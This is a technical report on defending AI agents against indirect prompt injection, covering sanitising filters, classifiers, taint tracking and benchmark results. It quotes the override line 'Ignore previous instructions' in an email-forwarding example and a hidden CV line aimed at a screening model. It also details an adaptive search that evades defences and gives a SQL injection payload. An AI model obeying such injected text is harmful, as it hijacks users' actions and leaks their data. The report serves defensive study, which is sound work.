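# Sanitising and tracking untrusted data in AI agent frameworks: how it works, how mature it is, and where it fails

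## How untrusted text reaches an agent's tools

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which are functions that read a mailbox, search the web, edit a file or make a payment. A program called an agent framework runs the model in a loop. It passes text to the model, carries out the function calls the model requests, and passes the results back. Strangers write much of the text in these results, since anyone can send an email or publish a web page, and a sentence in either may change what the agent does once the model has read it.

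In an indirect prompt injection attack, the attacker hides instructions in data that the agent will read, and the agent follows them instead of the user's. In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) writes that the attack may need no input from the user, and does not expect anyone to solve the problem permanently.

An agent framework can defend against untrusted text in two ways. Sanitisation removes or neutralises dangerous text before the model reads it. Information-flow control labels text with how far it can be trusted and who may see it, applies those labels to everything derived from the text, and blocks operations that the labels forbid. Where each defence fits depends on how the agent's loop works.

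### One pass through the agent loop

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, a study from Microsoft, give a typical office example. A user asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to the user's manager. The framework handles the request like this:

1. It builds a list of messages. A system message holds the developer's standing instructions and a user message holds the request. The framework adds a description of each available tool, turns everything into a single string and gives it to the model. That string is the model's context.
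2. The model produces text, which is either a final answer or a tool call: a structured request that names a function and its arguments. Here the model requests the function that reads emails. It cannot run the function itself, so the framework has to decide whether to do so.
3. The framework runs the function, puts the emails into a tool message and appends that message to the list.
4. The framework turns the longer list into a string and calls the model again. The model now requests the function that sends email, with the manager's address and a summary as arguments. The cycle continues until the model returns an answer instead of a tool call.

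Suppose, as Costa and colleagues do, that one of the emails is from a stranger and contains a single line, "Ignore previous instructions", followed by a demand to forward the top message in the mailbox to the stranger's address. At the next model call, that line is in the same string as the developer's instructions and the user's request. A marker in front of the tool message indicates that a tool produced it, but the marker is only more text. Training can teach a model to give the marker weight, but nothing guarantees that the model will. Willison (2025) writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that models follow instructions in content and cannot reliably rank those instructions by where they came from.

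If the model follows the attacker's instruction, it requests a call to the email-sending function with the attacker's address as an argument. The framework receives a valid tool call, in the same format as the one the user wanted and for a function the task requires. If the framework executes every valid call, it will send the email.

A blanket rule against following instructions in tool results would also block legitimate work. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to complete the tasks due today in a to-do app. To do this, the agent must read instructions from a tool result and act on them.

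### Where middleware can act

Middleware is code that the framework runs before or after every model call or tool call, whatever the application does. It can act on a tool result before the model reads it, on the context as it grows, and on a tool call before it runs.

Sanitisation should be applied to the tool result, where a filter can delete invisible text from a web page or a classifier can flag a suspicious email. This is also the natural place to attach labels, because the framework still has a record of which tool returned the text and from which source. Costa and colleagues store labels in a metadata field, which can cover a whole result or a single part of it. Labelling parts separately is useful for email, because a mail server can authenticate the sender's address but the sender can write anything in the body. Middleware can also put the body in a variable and show the planning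 model, which decides which tools to call, only the variable's name. A quarantined model, which has no tools, then reads the body and returns a value.

Middleware can apply taint tracking to an agent's context, passing an untrusted or secret label on to everything derived from the labelled data. In the simplest version, one untrusted email makes the whole conversation untrusted, and the model's next output inherits that label. This is deliberately cautious because the framework cannot trace precisely which sentences influenced the output. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that agents use to discover and call tools hosted on separate servers. In March 2026, its maintainers described a similar measure, in which the client software treats a session as tainted once a risky tool has run and requires stricter approval from then on.

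Middleware can also shrink the context. One defence that Costa and colleagues tested prompts the model to discard all unneeded tools before it starts the task. This would not help much in the email example, because the user's own request needs the sending function.

A policy check runs before a tool call executes. For the example above, Costa and colleagues propose a rule that forbids sending email to an external address while the context contains untrusted text, so the email is not sent even if the model follows the injected line. *StepGuard* (2026) instead uses a second model, called a guard model, to judge each step before the tool executes, and many applications ask the user for approval. Neither gives the certainty of a fixed rule, because a guard model can misjudge a call, and people who face constant confirmation prompts get tired and click through them.

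However, the fixed rule is only as reliable as the tracking that precedes it. Without labels, middleware at this point receives only a function name and some arguments, and it often cannot determine whether an address came from the user or from a stranger's email.

### What the attacker controls

Any claim that a defence works depends on a threat model, which states what the system trusts and what the attacker can do. Costa and colleagues trust the user, the developer's system message, the tool descriptions and the model. Their attacker can tamper with some of the data that tools return and observe the effects of certain tool calls, but cannot see the exchange between framework and model. In this scheme, a search of a corporate database returns confidential, trusted data, while a web search returns public, untrusted data. The web search may also leave traces that an outsider can see, for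 example in a website's visitor statistics.

This leaves out users who attack their own agent and ordinary mistakes, such as a model misreading a harmless request, which can do the same damage without an attacker.

The assumption that tool descriptions can be trusted looks like the weakest. It is reasonable for a company that writes its own tools, but much less so for someone who installs a stranger's Model Context Protocol (MCP) server. The protocol's maintainers warn that a server can declare a tool read-only and then delete the user's files. They say client software should treat such declarations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

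Within this threat model an attacker can cause three sorts of harm:

- A hijacked action is a tool call that the user never wanted, such as a bank transfer or a deleted file.
- A leaked secret is private data that reaches someone with no right to read it.
- A corrupted answer is a false or slanted response, with no unauthorised tool call behind it.

Corrupted answers are easy to overlook because the agent does exactly what the user asked. An email might contain an instruction to produce an empty summary. A quarantined model can follow that instruction even though it has no tools, and the agent then sends the empty summary to the right person. Costa and colleagues note that a stricter policy could refuse untrusted arguments as well as untrusted decisions. But such a policy would also stop the agent from sending legitimate summaries of strangers' emails. Their evaluation did not count attacks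 that only altered text as successes, so a score of zero in that study covers only actions and leaks, not corrupted answers.

### The lethal trifecta

An agent can leak private data only if it has access to that data, reads untrusted content, and can send data out. Willison named this combination the lethal trifecta. An attacker who controls one piece of the content can then make the agent fetch private data and send it to them.

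An agent can send data out in ways that are not obvious from its list of tools. It can use a tool that loads an image from a web address, or give the user a link to click, because either address can contain the stolen text. Willison cites GitHub's MCP server as one product that supplied all three capabilities. It could read public issues, which anyone can file, access private code repositories, and open pull requests that exposed their contents.

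More often, users put the combination together themselves. The Model Context Protocol maintainers cite a demonstration with a malicious calendar event, a calendar server and a tool that runs code on the user's machine. They conclude that risk depends on the whole session, because whether a tool that searches email is safe depends on what else the agent can do. Even if every tool passes an individual review, a session that combines them can still leak data.

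Removing any one of the three capabilities prevents this kind of theft. In the product flaws that Willison collected, vendors usually blocked the route by which data left. That does little to prevent the other harms. An agent with no private data can still delete files on an attacker's instruction, and the attacker's text can corrupt an answer if the model only reads it.

Labels let a framework apply the same reasoning to individual pieces of data. An integrity label records how trusted the data is, and a confidentiality label records who may read it. The body of an email from a stranger is typically both untrusted and private, so it must not influence consequential actions or be sent to anyone who isn't permitted to read it.

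To assign such labels, the framework needs provenance, the record of where data came from and what it was derived from. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such records, distinguishes influence from support, since a tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it. For security, influence is what matters, because an attack succeeds if the attacker's text changes which tool the agent calls, whether or not the text justifies that call.

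### Injection attempts on the public web

Injected instructions are already common on the web, though most are crude. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl, added results from two internet-scanning services, and confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. About 70% were in places browsers never display, such as response headers, comments and metadata. Site owners planted many of them to disrupt or detect automated scrapers, and only 13 tried to extract secrets. The search relied on known English phrases, so it will have missed subtler injections.

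The same group tested 100 of the injections on 13 models, which were asked to summarise the page. When the models received plain text, they followed the injected instruction in 3.9% of trials, and small models did so in 8%. With a snapshot that preserved the page's structure, the overall rate fell to 1.1%. Raw page code also produced a low rate, but partly because some inputs were too long for some models, which then gave no usable answer. Converting a page to plain text removes the signs that a sentence was hidden, so a framework that does this can make the attack easier. The models had no tools in these trials, so the rates do not measure how often an injection would hijack an agent's actions.

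Google separately scanned the same public archive and reported in April 2026 that malicious injections had risen by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It found little sophistication and few serious attempts at theft. Neither project had access to private mailboxes, which matter more for an office agent. The evidence about mailboxes is thinner, but *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in October that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails designed to manipulate AI assistants as well as human readers.

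### How AgentDojo measures attacks and defences

Web scans show what attackers try. To test defences against these attacks, researchers often use AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an office workspace, a bank, a travel service and the messaging app Slack. *AgentDojo* (2024) introduced the benchmark with 97 realistic tasks and 629 security test cases. Costa and colleagues used a version with 97 user tasks (legitimate requests) and 36 injection tasks (attackers' goals). They paired each user task with every injection task in the same environment.

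The benchmark plants the attacker's text where a real attacker could write, such as in an email or a file. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) notes that the text appears inside realistic content and not just at the end of a tool's response. After the agent finishes, fixed functions check the simulated world to see whether an email went out or money moved, so no language model has to judge the result. The benchmark measures utility, which is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes, and the attack success rate, which is the share of attempted attacks that achieve the attacker's goal.

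An agent should be tested on both task completion and resistance to attack, since one that refuses every tool call is safe but useless. With no defence and no attack, the basic agent of Costa and colleagues, running OpenAI's GPT-4o, completed 75% of workspace tasks, 70% of travel tasks, 98.8% of banking tasks and 93.3% of Slack tasks. They then attacked it with injected text that spelled out the tool calls the attacker wanted. AgentDojo's automatic checks counted 160 successful attacks, which manual inspection reduced to 152. These checks are even less reliable when a defence is switched on, because they sometimes recorded a success although the policy had blocked the tool call.

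Some of the four environments are harder to protect than others. In some tasks the agent must see a tool's result before choosing its next step, such as checking for a meeting request before creating a calendar entry. By the study's classification, these make up 5% of workspace tasks and 10% of travel tasks, but 43.8% of banking tasks and 42.9% of Slack tasks. A defence that hides untrusted text from the planning model will have the most trouble with these tasks, and an average over all four environments can conceal that weakness.

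AgentDojo's original paper described its attacks as relatively simple. A low success rate for fixed attack text is weak evidence that a defence would stop an attacker who studies it and keeps rewriting the text to get past it. AgentDojo's tasks are also dated. *StepGuard* also reports on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with longer tasks in which some third-party instructions are helpful and a defence can lose points for ignoring them.

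## Filters and rewriters that clean text before the model reads it

A filter on tool results takes text as input and returns text, so a developer can add one without changing the model, the tools or the application. Filters range from the simplest, which delete invisible characters, to the most complex, which use a second language model to rewrite the whole result without the attacker's instructions.

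Several of these filters reduce attack success on AgentDojo to close to zero. Nearly all of those scores come from tests with fixed attack text, and the filters have performed badly when researchers let the attacker adapt.

### Hidden characters and markup

Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes characters that do not show on a screen. An attacker can use them to hide a sentence in an email or web page, and a person who opens it sees nothing unusual. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) tests models on two such encodings, one of which uses the Tags block, a range of invisible characters that mirrors the ordinary keyboard characters. Security researchers have documented since 2024 that several leading models read these characters as normal text and follow instructions written in them, according to *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026).

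A stripping filter removes every character on a fixed list from a string. It needs no model and takes almost no time. It can damage a little legitimate text, since Persian spelling uses one of the zero-width characters and a few flag emoji contain Unicode tag characters. It does not stop instructions written in ordinary letters.

A filter that converts markup to plain text should delete the invisible parts of the page first, because the plain text won't show which sentences were hidden.

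Fixed rules can also target visible text. The sanitiser in *SPILLWAY* (2026) removes forged headers that imitate a system or user message. It also replaces sentences that address the agent about its task, claims that a payee's bank account has changed, and text from the test benchmark's attack template. It makes no model call, so it is fast and predictable. But it would also remove a supplier's genuine notice of a new account, and when a sentence addresses the agent, it deletes everything from there to the end of that tool result. The template rule is also a reason to distrust the filter's score, since it helps on the benchmark but may not help elsewhere.

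### Marking untrusted text

Spotlighting, which Hines and colleagues proposed in 2024, marks untrusted text without removing any of it. The framework puts delimiters around each tool result or makes a simple change to the text, such as placing a special character between words. It also adds an instruction to the prompt that the model should not obey anything marked this way. A related method, sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the tool result. Both methods require only some extra text in the context.

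Spotlighting cut attack success from over 50% to under 2% in early results cited in *CommandSans* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025). Later tests on agents were much less encouraging. In *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran four fixed attacks on a GPT-4o agent in AgentDojo. The highest success rate of any attack was 42.5% with no defence, 32.1% with delimiters and 21.8% with sandwiching. Utility without an attack was 81.4% with no defence, 77.3% with delimiters and 82.5% with sandwiching.

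These methods fail because a delimiter is only more text, which is also why the framework's own tool-message markers fail. Researchers now use spotlighting mainly as a baseline for evaluating other defences.

### Classifiers that block suspicious text

A classifier scores how likely a tool result is to contain an injection. If the score passes a threshold, the framework drops the result or stops the task. Most of these classifiers are small models, so they are quick and inexpensive to run. But the framework doesn't remove only the suspect text, so after a false alarm the user loses the whole tool result and often the task.

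*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026), a comparison of fifteen detectors, provides the best evidence on how often this happens. Liu replayed the correct tool calls for every task in AgentDojo and every retail and airline task in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. No language model took part, so the 339 tool results from AgentDojo and 1,533 from τ-bench were harmless by construction. Liu then planted attacks, replayed the same calls and labelled a result as injected if it had changed.

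False alarm rates varied widely between classifiers. PIGuard, a classifier from 2025, gave the message "Password updated." a score of 1.00. At its default threshold, it flagged 29.5% of harmless AgentDojo results. Because most tasks involve several results, this would have stopped 59.8% of the tasks. One version of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 flagged 0.6% of the harmless results, and the other flagged none.

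Liu set each detector's threshold so that 1% of harmless results caused a false alarm, then compared how many injections each one caught. PIGuard caught 95.1% of those in BIPIA, a benchmark of emails, tables and code, but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. Its training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. Across all the detectors, rank on BIPIA had almost no correlation with rank on AgentDojo (0.01). Horizon-Labs, the best detector on both agent benchmarks, was trained on agent-style inputs, and its training data didn't overlap with any of the benchmarks. It caught 82.2% of injections in AgentDojo and all of them in τ-bench, but 37.7% in BIPIA. So a detector works on text that resembles its training inputs, and one picked from a public leaderboard may be useless for a team's own agent.

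False-alarm figures can depend on the set-up. When Das and colleagues put a detector called Sentinel in front of a GPT-4o agent, the agent's utility without an attack fell from 69.1% to 7.2%. Yet Liu found that two versions of Sentinel flagged only 0.9% and 2.1% of harmless AgentDojo results. The most likely reason seems to be that they fed text to the detector differently, though neither Liu nor Das and colleagues discuss the difference in results.

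Adjusting the detection threshold does not fix a weak detector. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tested three detectors across the full range of thresholds, and the trade-off between catching attacks and sparing harmless text remained. The worst false alarms came from harmless text with security vocabulary, which received near-certain injection scores though it contained no override instructions. An agent that reads security bulletins or incident reports would often encounter this problem.

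### A million tool results

Even a 1% false-alarm rate can produce many false alarms, because almost everything an agent reads is harmless. Suppose an agent service handles a million tool results, 100 of which contain an injection. This assumed number is fairly high for web pages, because the web survey by Khodayari and colleagues found roughly ten affected pages per million addresses. Suppose also that the service's detector matches the best AgentDojo figures above, with a hit rate of 82.2% and a false-alarm rate of 1%.

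- Of the 100 malicious results, the detector catches 82 and misses 18.
- Of the 999,900 harmless results, it flags 1%, which is 9,999.
- It raises 10,081 alarms in total, and 82 of them are real. That is 0.8%, or about one in 123.

AgentDojo tasks involve about 3.5 tool results each. If false alarms occur at random, the detector would interrupt about 3.5% of harmless tasks. Reviewers would see more than a hundred false alarms for each attack, and would probably start dismissing alarms without checking them.

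For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 12,000. Current tests are too small to show whether any detector achieves this. Horizon-Labs raised no false alarms on the 339 harmless AgentDojo results at its default threshold, but a detector with a true false-alarm rate of almost 1% could also raise none by chance. On the larger τ-bench set it flagged 0.7%, which would mean about 7,000 false alarms in a million.

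### Models that delete or rewrite instructions

When a filter removes only the suspicious part of a tool result, a false alarm does much less harm because the agent can still use the rest.

CommandSans, a filter built by Das and colleagues, works on individual tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model with 279 million parameters identifies the tokens that belong to instructions to an AI system, and the filter deletes those tokens. It keeps instructions to human readers, such as a request to post an application form. Because the model only labels text and cannot follow instructions, an injection cannot hijack it.

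The first version of CommandSans was trained on 4,000 ordinary samples that contained no attacks. The second version added 5,431 synthetic tool results with planted attacks to the training data. It cut attack success on AgentDojo from 34.7% to 3.5% for GPT-4o and from 16.0% to 0.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without attacks, Gemini's utility fell from 79.4% to 74.2% while GPT-4o's rose from 69.1% to 77.3%, which suggests that differences of a few points on 97 tasks are mostly noise.

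Das and colleagues found that on coding questions the filter removed the attacker's instruction but left the malicious code in place. The filter could also delete instructions the agent needs, such as entries in the to-do app mentioned earlier, if they address an AI system. *PARSE* (2026) suggests that legal and financial wording such as "shall" could also trigger the filter, though nobody has tested this.

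*PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) prompts an off-the-shelf language model to decide whether a tool result contains an injection and, if so, to copy it out. Ordinary code then finds the copied text in the original, allowing for small differences in spacing and punctuation, and deletes the whole passage. With GPT-4.1 in both roles, attack success on AgentDojo fell from 54.5% to 0.0%, and the filter wrongly flagged 0.56% of clean results. The older GPT-3.5 wrongly flagged 11% of clean results and missed 16% of contaminated ones, so the method depends heavily on the model used.

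Shi and colleagues reported utility only under attack, where PromptArmor improves it because the agent returns to the user's task. Wang and colleagues, who had to rebuild PromptArmor because its makers had released no code, also measured utility without an attack. They found that it fell from 81.4% to 72.2%, partly because the filter sometimes removed harmless text.

DataFilter, built by Wang and colleagues, writes a clean copy of the data. They trained an open model with 8 billion parameters on 19,000 ordinary pairs of an instruction and its data, plus versions with another sample's instruction planted in the data. The target output was always the data without the planted instruction. The filter also needs to see the user's request. An early version without it stopped every AgentDojo attack by deleting everything that looked like an instruction, including many sentences the agent needed.

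A model that copies text can make mistakes. Early versions sometimes invented an ending for the data or repeated it without stopping, and the team had to train the model to avoid both faults. Filtering structured data as a single string could break its format, so the final system filters each field separately. The system also works poorly when the user's message is very long, so the developer then has to extract the actual request.

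On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, the most effective of the four fixed attacks succeeded 1.2% of the time against DataFilter, and utility without an attack was 79.4%, two percentage points below the undefended agent. Wang and colleagues estimate that DataFilter adds about half a second and $0.0005 to a task, which increases the time by 17.5% with GPT-4o and 4% with the slower GPT-5.1. On these figures, it is the best of the rewriters because it gives similar protection while discarding the smallest amount of useful content.

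Other systems add safeguards to the same idea. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) deletes a suspicious sentence along with any suspicious neighbours, which catches injections that span several sentences but puts more legitimate text at risk. SIC, a rewriter described in *No More, No Less* (2026), adds a known test instruction to every tool result before rewriting it. If the test instruction survives, the system treats the rewriter as compromised by an attack and halts. A second model then inspects the cleaned text and can also halt the run. An attacker who only wants to stop the agent could presumably trigger these halts deliberately.

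### The firewall study and what near-zero scores mean

Scores this low could mean that the filters work or that the benchmark attacks are weak. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Indirect Prompt Injections* with a very simple rewriter, which they called a firewall around the tools. They gave an ordinary language model the user's task and each tool result, with a fixed prompt to return the result without suspicious content. A second firewall, the minimiser, removed unnecessary private data from the arguments of each tool call before the tool ran.

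On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, the rewriter alone cut attack success from 57.7% to 0.0%. Utility rose from 50.0% to 69.2% under attack but fell from 83.0% to 74.1% without an attack. Adding the minimiser did not improve security, and it reduced utility without an attack to 58.4% because it removed information the tools needed. The rewriter also cut attack success to zero on τ-bench and to 0.3% or less on InjecAgent, a benchmark of simulated tool outputs with planted instructions.

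On a fourth benchmark, Agent Security Bench, 16.3% of attacks still succeeded. The study nevertheless claims perfect security on all four, arguing that this benchmark counts any call to certain tools as a successful attack, even when the tool does something harmless.

The benchmarks had further faults. In some AgentDojo tasks, the injected text overwrote information that the agent needed, such as the amounts on a bill, so even an agent that resisted the attack could not finish the task. Some of the automatic checks failed an agent for sending one message too many. After Bhagwatkar and colleagues fixed these faults, an undefended agent's utility under attack rose from 60.9% to 72.2%. Agent Security Bench forced the attacker's tools into the agent's selection. When the agent could choose its tools freely, attack success against an undefended agent fell from 73.6% to 9.3%.

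The attacks themselves were the bigger problem. Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested defences on AgentDojo's Slack tasks with three stages of attack, each applied only where the previous one had failed. AgentDojo's own attack never got past the rewriter. Seven templates that disguised the injection as harmless background information then succeeded in 12.5% of cases. Finally, a language model that had been told about the defence revised its attacks over ten rounds, which raised the total to 30%. PromptArmor failed in 75.5% of cases, mostly against the disguised templates.

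A score of zero on the standard AgentDojo attacks therefore shows that a defence matches what a single prompt can do. It does not help a buyer choose between two products that both score zero, because one may fail more than twice as often as the other against an attacker making a modest effort.

### Tests in which the attacker adapts

Ten rounds on one set of tasks is a small test. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes much more extensive attacks on 12 published defences, by a team with members from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Ten of the defences address prompt injection and two address jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden output from a model. Most of the 12 had near-zero attack success in their original evaluations, but the team's attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

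For most of the agent defences, the team used an automated search on 80 AgentDojo scenarios:

1. A language model proposes several versions of the injected text.
2. The defended agent runs with each version.
3. A second model rates from 1 to 10 how close each version came to the attacker's goal.
4. The first model sees earlier attempts with their ratings and tries to improve on them, for up to 800 queries to the agent.

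When the defence was a classifier, the search also had access to the classifier's confidence score. The team used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model against some other defences. It also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

These are Nasr and colleagues' search results for marking and classifiers, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model. Protect AI and Google's Model Armor are also classifiers.

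| Defence | Utility without an attack | Success of a fixed attack | Success of the adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% |
| Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% |
| Prompt Guard | 72% | 26% | 94% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% |

Marking the text made almost no difference. PIGuard resisted injections best, but the agent lost nearly half its utility with it, which is consistent with the false alarms Liu measured. Many of the successful injections read like ordinary office procedure and did not openly contradict the user. A classifier strict enough to flag them would also flag much legitimate business email.

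The choice of model mattered more than most of the filters did. OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini with no filter resisted every fixed attack, but the search still succeeded against it 75% of the time. This is perhaps the clearest evidence that resistance to fixed attacks is a poor predictor of resistance to a determined attacker.

People did better than the search. In 29 scenarios that both attempted, the search succeeded in 69%, while the participants as a group succeeded in all of them. The comparison somewhat favours the participants, because up to several hundred people tried each scenario and the search ran once.

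The search was allowed 800 tries and saw a confidence score, while someone who emails a stranger's agent usually gets no feedback. But many of these classifiers are free to download, so an attacker can rehearse on a private copy. Where the search succeeded, it also needed few attempts, with a median of 14 queries against spotlighting and 46 against PIGuard.

None of the 12 defences was a rewriter of the kind described above, but one of the study's lead contributors ran the same type of search for Wang and colleagues. It succeeded 83% of the time against DataFilter and 93% against PromptArmor. Wang and colleagues had earlier hand-written attacks aimed specifically at DataFilter, and none of them worked on AgentDojo. A developer's own attempts to break a defence are evidently a poor guide to its strength, even when the developer is candid about its limits, as this team was.

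### Replications and replies in 2026

Later work has mostly confirmed the result, although the size of the effect depends on the attacker's budget and on the model. In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model on 100 examples, then tested it across 13 benchmarks. The attacker could query the defended system but not look inside it. They concluded that none of the eight defences they examined could both resist adaptive attacks and keep utility high. PromptArmor's original evaluation included adaptive attacks and found it robust, but in *WARD* (2026), adaptive attacks succeeded against it about 92% of the time on average.

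Smaller budgets produced smaller effects. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the most successful fixed and adaptive attacks on each defence. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the average success rate rose from 21.7% for fixed attacks to 41.8% for adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, the increase was 11.5 points.

*CounterSteer* (2026) gave its attacker six rounds of rewriting. Prompt Guard 2 reduced attack success from 67% to 53% on one open model, gpt-oss-20b, and from 73% to 67% on another, Qwen3-30B. PIGuard reduced it further, to 17% and 36%. In *CausalArmor* (2026), PIGuard cut attack success with Gemini 3 Pro from 89% to 6%, but it also cut utility without an attack from 74% to 55%. The attacker in that test eavesdrops on the conversation and tailors the injection to it, which is different from searching for text that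 a particular classifier misses. Across these studies, PIGuard consistently resists adaptive attackers better than the other ready-made classifiers but also blocks a lot of legitimate work.

Some newer defences have better reported results under adaptive attack. *MINE* (2026) removes passages that a relevance test marks as suspect. In the paper's own test, an attack designed with full knowledge of the method succeeded 4.8% of the time on short documents and 23.2% on long ones. The model in this test answered questions about documents and had no tools to misuse. Given what happened to DataFilter, independent attackers should test *MINE* before anyone relies on these numbers.

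A failed attack can also mean that the attacker was weak. *RAISED* (2026) ran the PISmith attacker against several defended models, and in most cases the attacker's training never found a successful injection to learn from. The paper rightly does not report this as robustness, and the same caution applies to the many papers that treat a failed automated attack as a pass.

Models themselves have become more resistant to prompt injection since 2025, but persistent attackers still get through some of the time. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026) tested current models against an attacker built on Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The most resistant model, also Gemini 4 Argon, withstood 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries and 66% at the full budget. The next section explains formally why no filter for natural language can be complete.

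### Filters as one layer of defence

Nasr and colleagues still regard detectors as useful against unsophisticated attacks, and most of the injections found on the public web so far are crude. A lightweight filter can remove most of the danger from these. It also makes a skilled attacker work harder, though the query counts above suggest that this means dozens of extra attempts.

It is less clear that stacking filters helps. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) reports that one of its detectors caught every test attack until an attacker adapted, and then caught none. A combination of several detectors still caught all 20 adapted attacks, but the attacker had aimed them only at the single detector. Nasr and colleagues also attacked combined guardrails and got past them.

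Checks in ordinary code have worked better when what they protect is easy to define. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defences against an adaptive attacker that tried to extract secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in application code that checked each response before delivery let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. This narrow task suited code, which can search for a known secret much more easily than it can recognise a harmful email. Some agent frameworks instead filter text by who wrote it, so they don't have to judge its content.

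A filter has a more modest job, and can do it well, when it is backed by a firm check on actions. *SPILLWAY* pairs its sanitiser with a separate mechanism that blocks harmful actions. That mechanism can stop a payment to an attacker, but a model that has read the injection may keep pursuing the attacker's goal and never finish the user's task. Removing the injection lets the agent continue with that task. The evidence for rewriters is strongest here, with the simple firewall raising utility under attack by 19 points. If the filter misses an injection, the agent loses some utility, but the action check can still stop the payment.

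This arrangement only works if the framework still treats filtered text as untrusted. A developer who lets an agent send money because the filter approved an email is using a classifier with an 82% hit rate as a security boundary.

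## Why natural language has no complete sanitiser

A complete sanitiser for agents would have to make every possible text harmless and leave legitimate content intact. Web developers solved a similar problem with databases, and their fix works whatever an attacker types. But it relies on a strict separation of code and data, which natural language doesn't have.

### How databases keep code and data apart

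Most databases take commands in a language called SQL. Suppose a website looks up a customer's invoices, and its developer builds the command by joining pieces of text:

```
"SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE customer = '" + name + "'"
```

A customer who types Lee gets Lee's invoices. An attacker types `' OR '1'='1` instead, and the database receives this:

```
SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE customer = '' OR '1'='1'
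```

The attacker's first quotation mark ends the name, so the rest becomes part of the command. Since 1 always equals 1, the database returns everyone's invoices. This attack is called SQL injection.

The developer could clean the input by marking each quotation mark as an ordinary character. This often works, because SQL has an exact grammar and only a few characters can end a quoted value. But developers forget to do it, and it doesn't help where the command contains an unquoted value, such as a number. A parameterised query is more reliable:

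```
SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE customer = ?
```

The database's parser reads this text and works out its structure, which is a search of one table for one value. The program supplies the name separately, and the database uses it in place of the question mark. Nothing in the name can change the structure, so the database treats the attacker's input as a name, which matches no customer.

A parameterised query treats all input as data, whether or not it looks dangerous. It therefore doesn't reject harmless names like O'Brien because of the apostrophe, and there is no filter for an attacker to evade. But this only protects queries that developers write this way, and US agencies were still urging software makers to eliminate SQL injection in 2024.

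### A model has no parser to enforce the boundary

A language model has no parser that separates instructions from data. It predicts the next token from its whole context, whoever wrote each part. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C (2025) warns security professionals not to treat the two attacks as the same flaw. SQL injection has a fix that removes the cause. The defences against prompt injection, such as detecting attacks, marking data and training models to prefer instructions, all try to add a distinction that the underlying technology does not make. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is.

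In the post's example, a recruiter asks a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve them for interview. Blocking known phrases won't solve this, because the candidate can always reword the line.

David C suggests that developers think of the model as a "confused deputy", a program that an outsider can trick into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises limiting the damage with fixed rules outside the model. For example, an agent that reads a stranger's email should have only the privileges the developer would give that stranger. If an organisation can't accept the remaining risk, it may have to give up that use of a language model.

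This argument applies to current models, and a future model may have a separate input for data. That would identify where a sentence came from, but the agent would still have to decide whether to act on it.

### The same sentence can be content or a command

An email might end with "Please forward this to accounts." If the user asked for a summary, this sentence is content that the summary should probably mention. If the user asked the agent to deal with the requests in the inbox, it is an instruction the agent should follow. If a fraudster wrote it, following it may send a fake invoice to the people who pay invoices. A filter can't distinguish these cases from the email alone, because the words are the same in each. Databases don't have this problem, because a customer's name is never supposed to be a command.

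To test this, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, built 4,200 pairs of business emails. The two emails in a pair differ by one clause, and neither contains typical attack phrases. In one, the sender claims that company policy or an earlier agreement already authorises the user's assistant to act, for example by sending an acknowledgement. In the other, the sender makes no such claim, but may mention that an automated reply would be fine.

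Two versions of the Prompt Guard classifier scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the emails apart, on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Developers could presumably train a classifier to spot claims of authority, but it would flag the true ones too. Whether the assistant should reply depends on what the user asked for, and the classifiers received only the email.

### What the impossibility proofs establish

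Several groups have published proofs that filters must fail. Most address a different problem, in which a user tries to get forbidden output from a model, so they apply only partly to injection.

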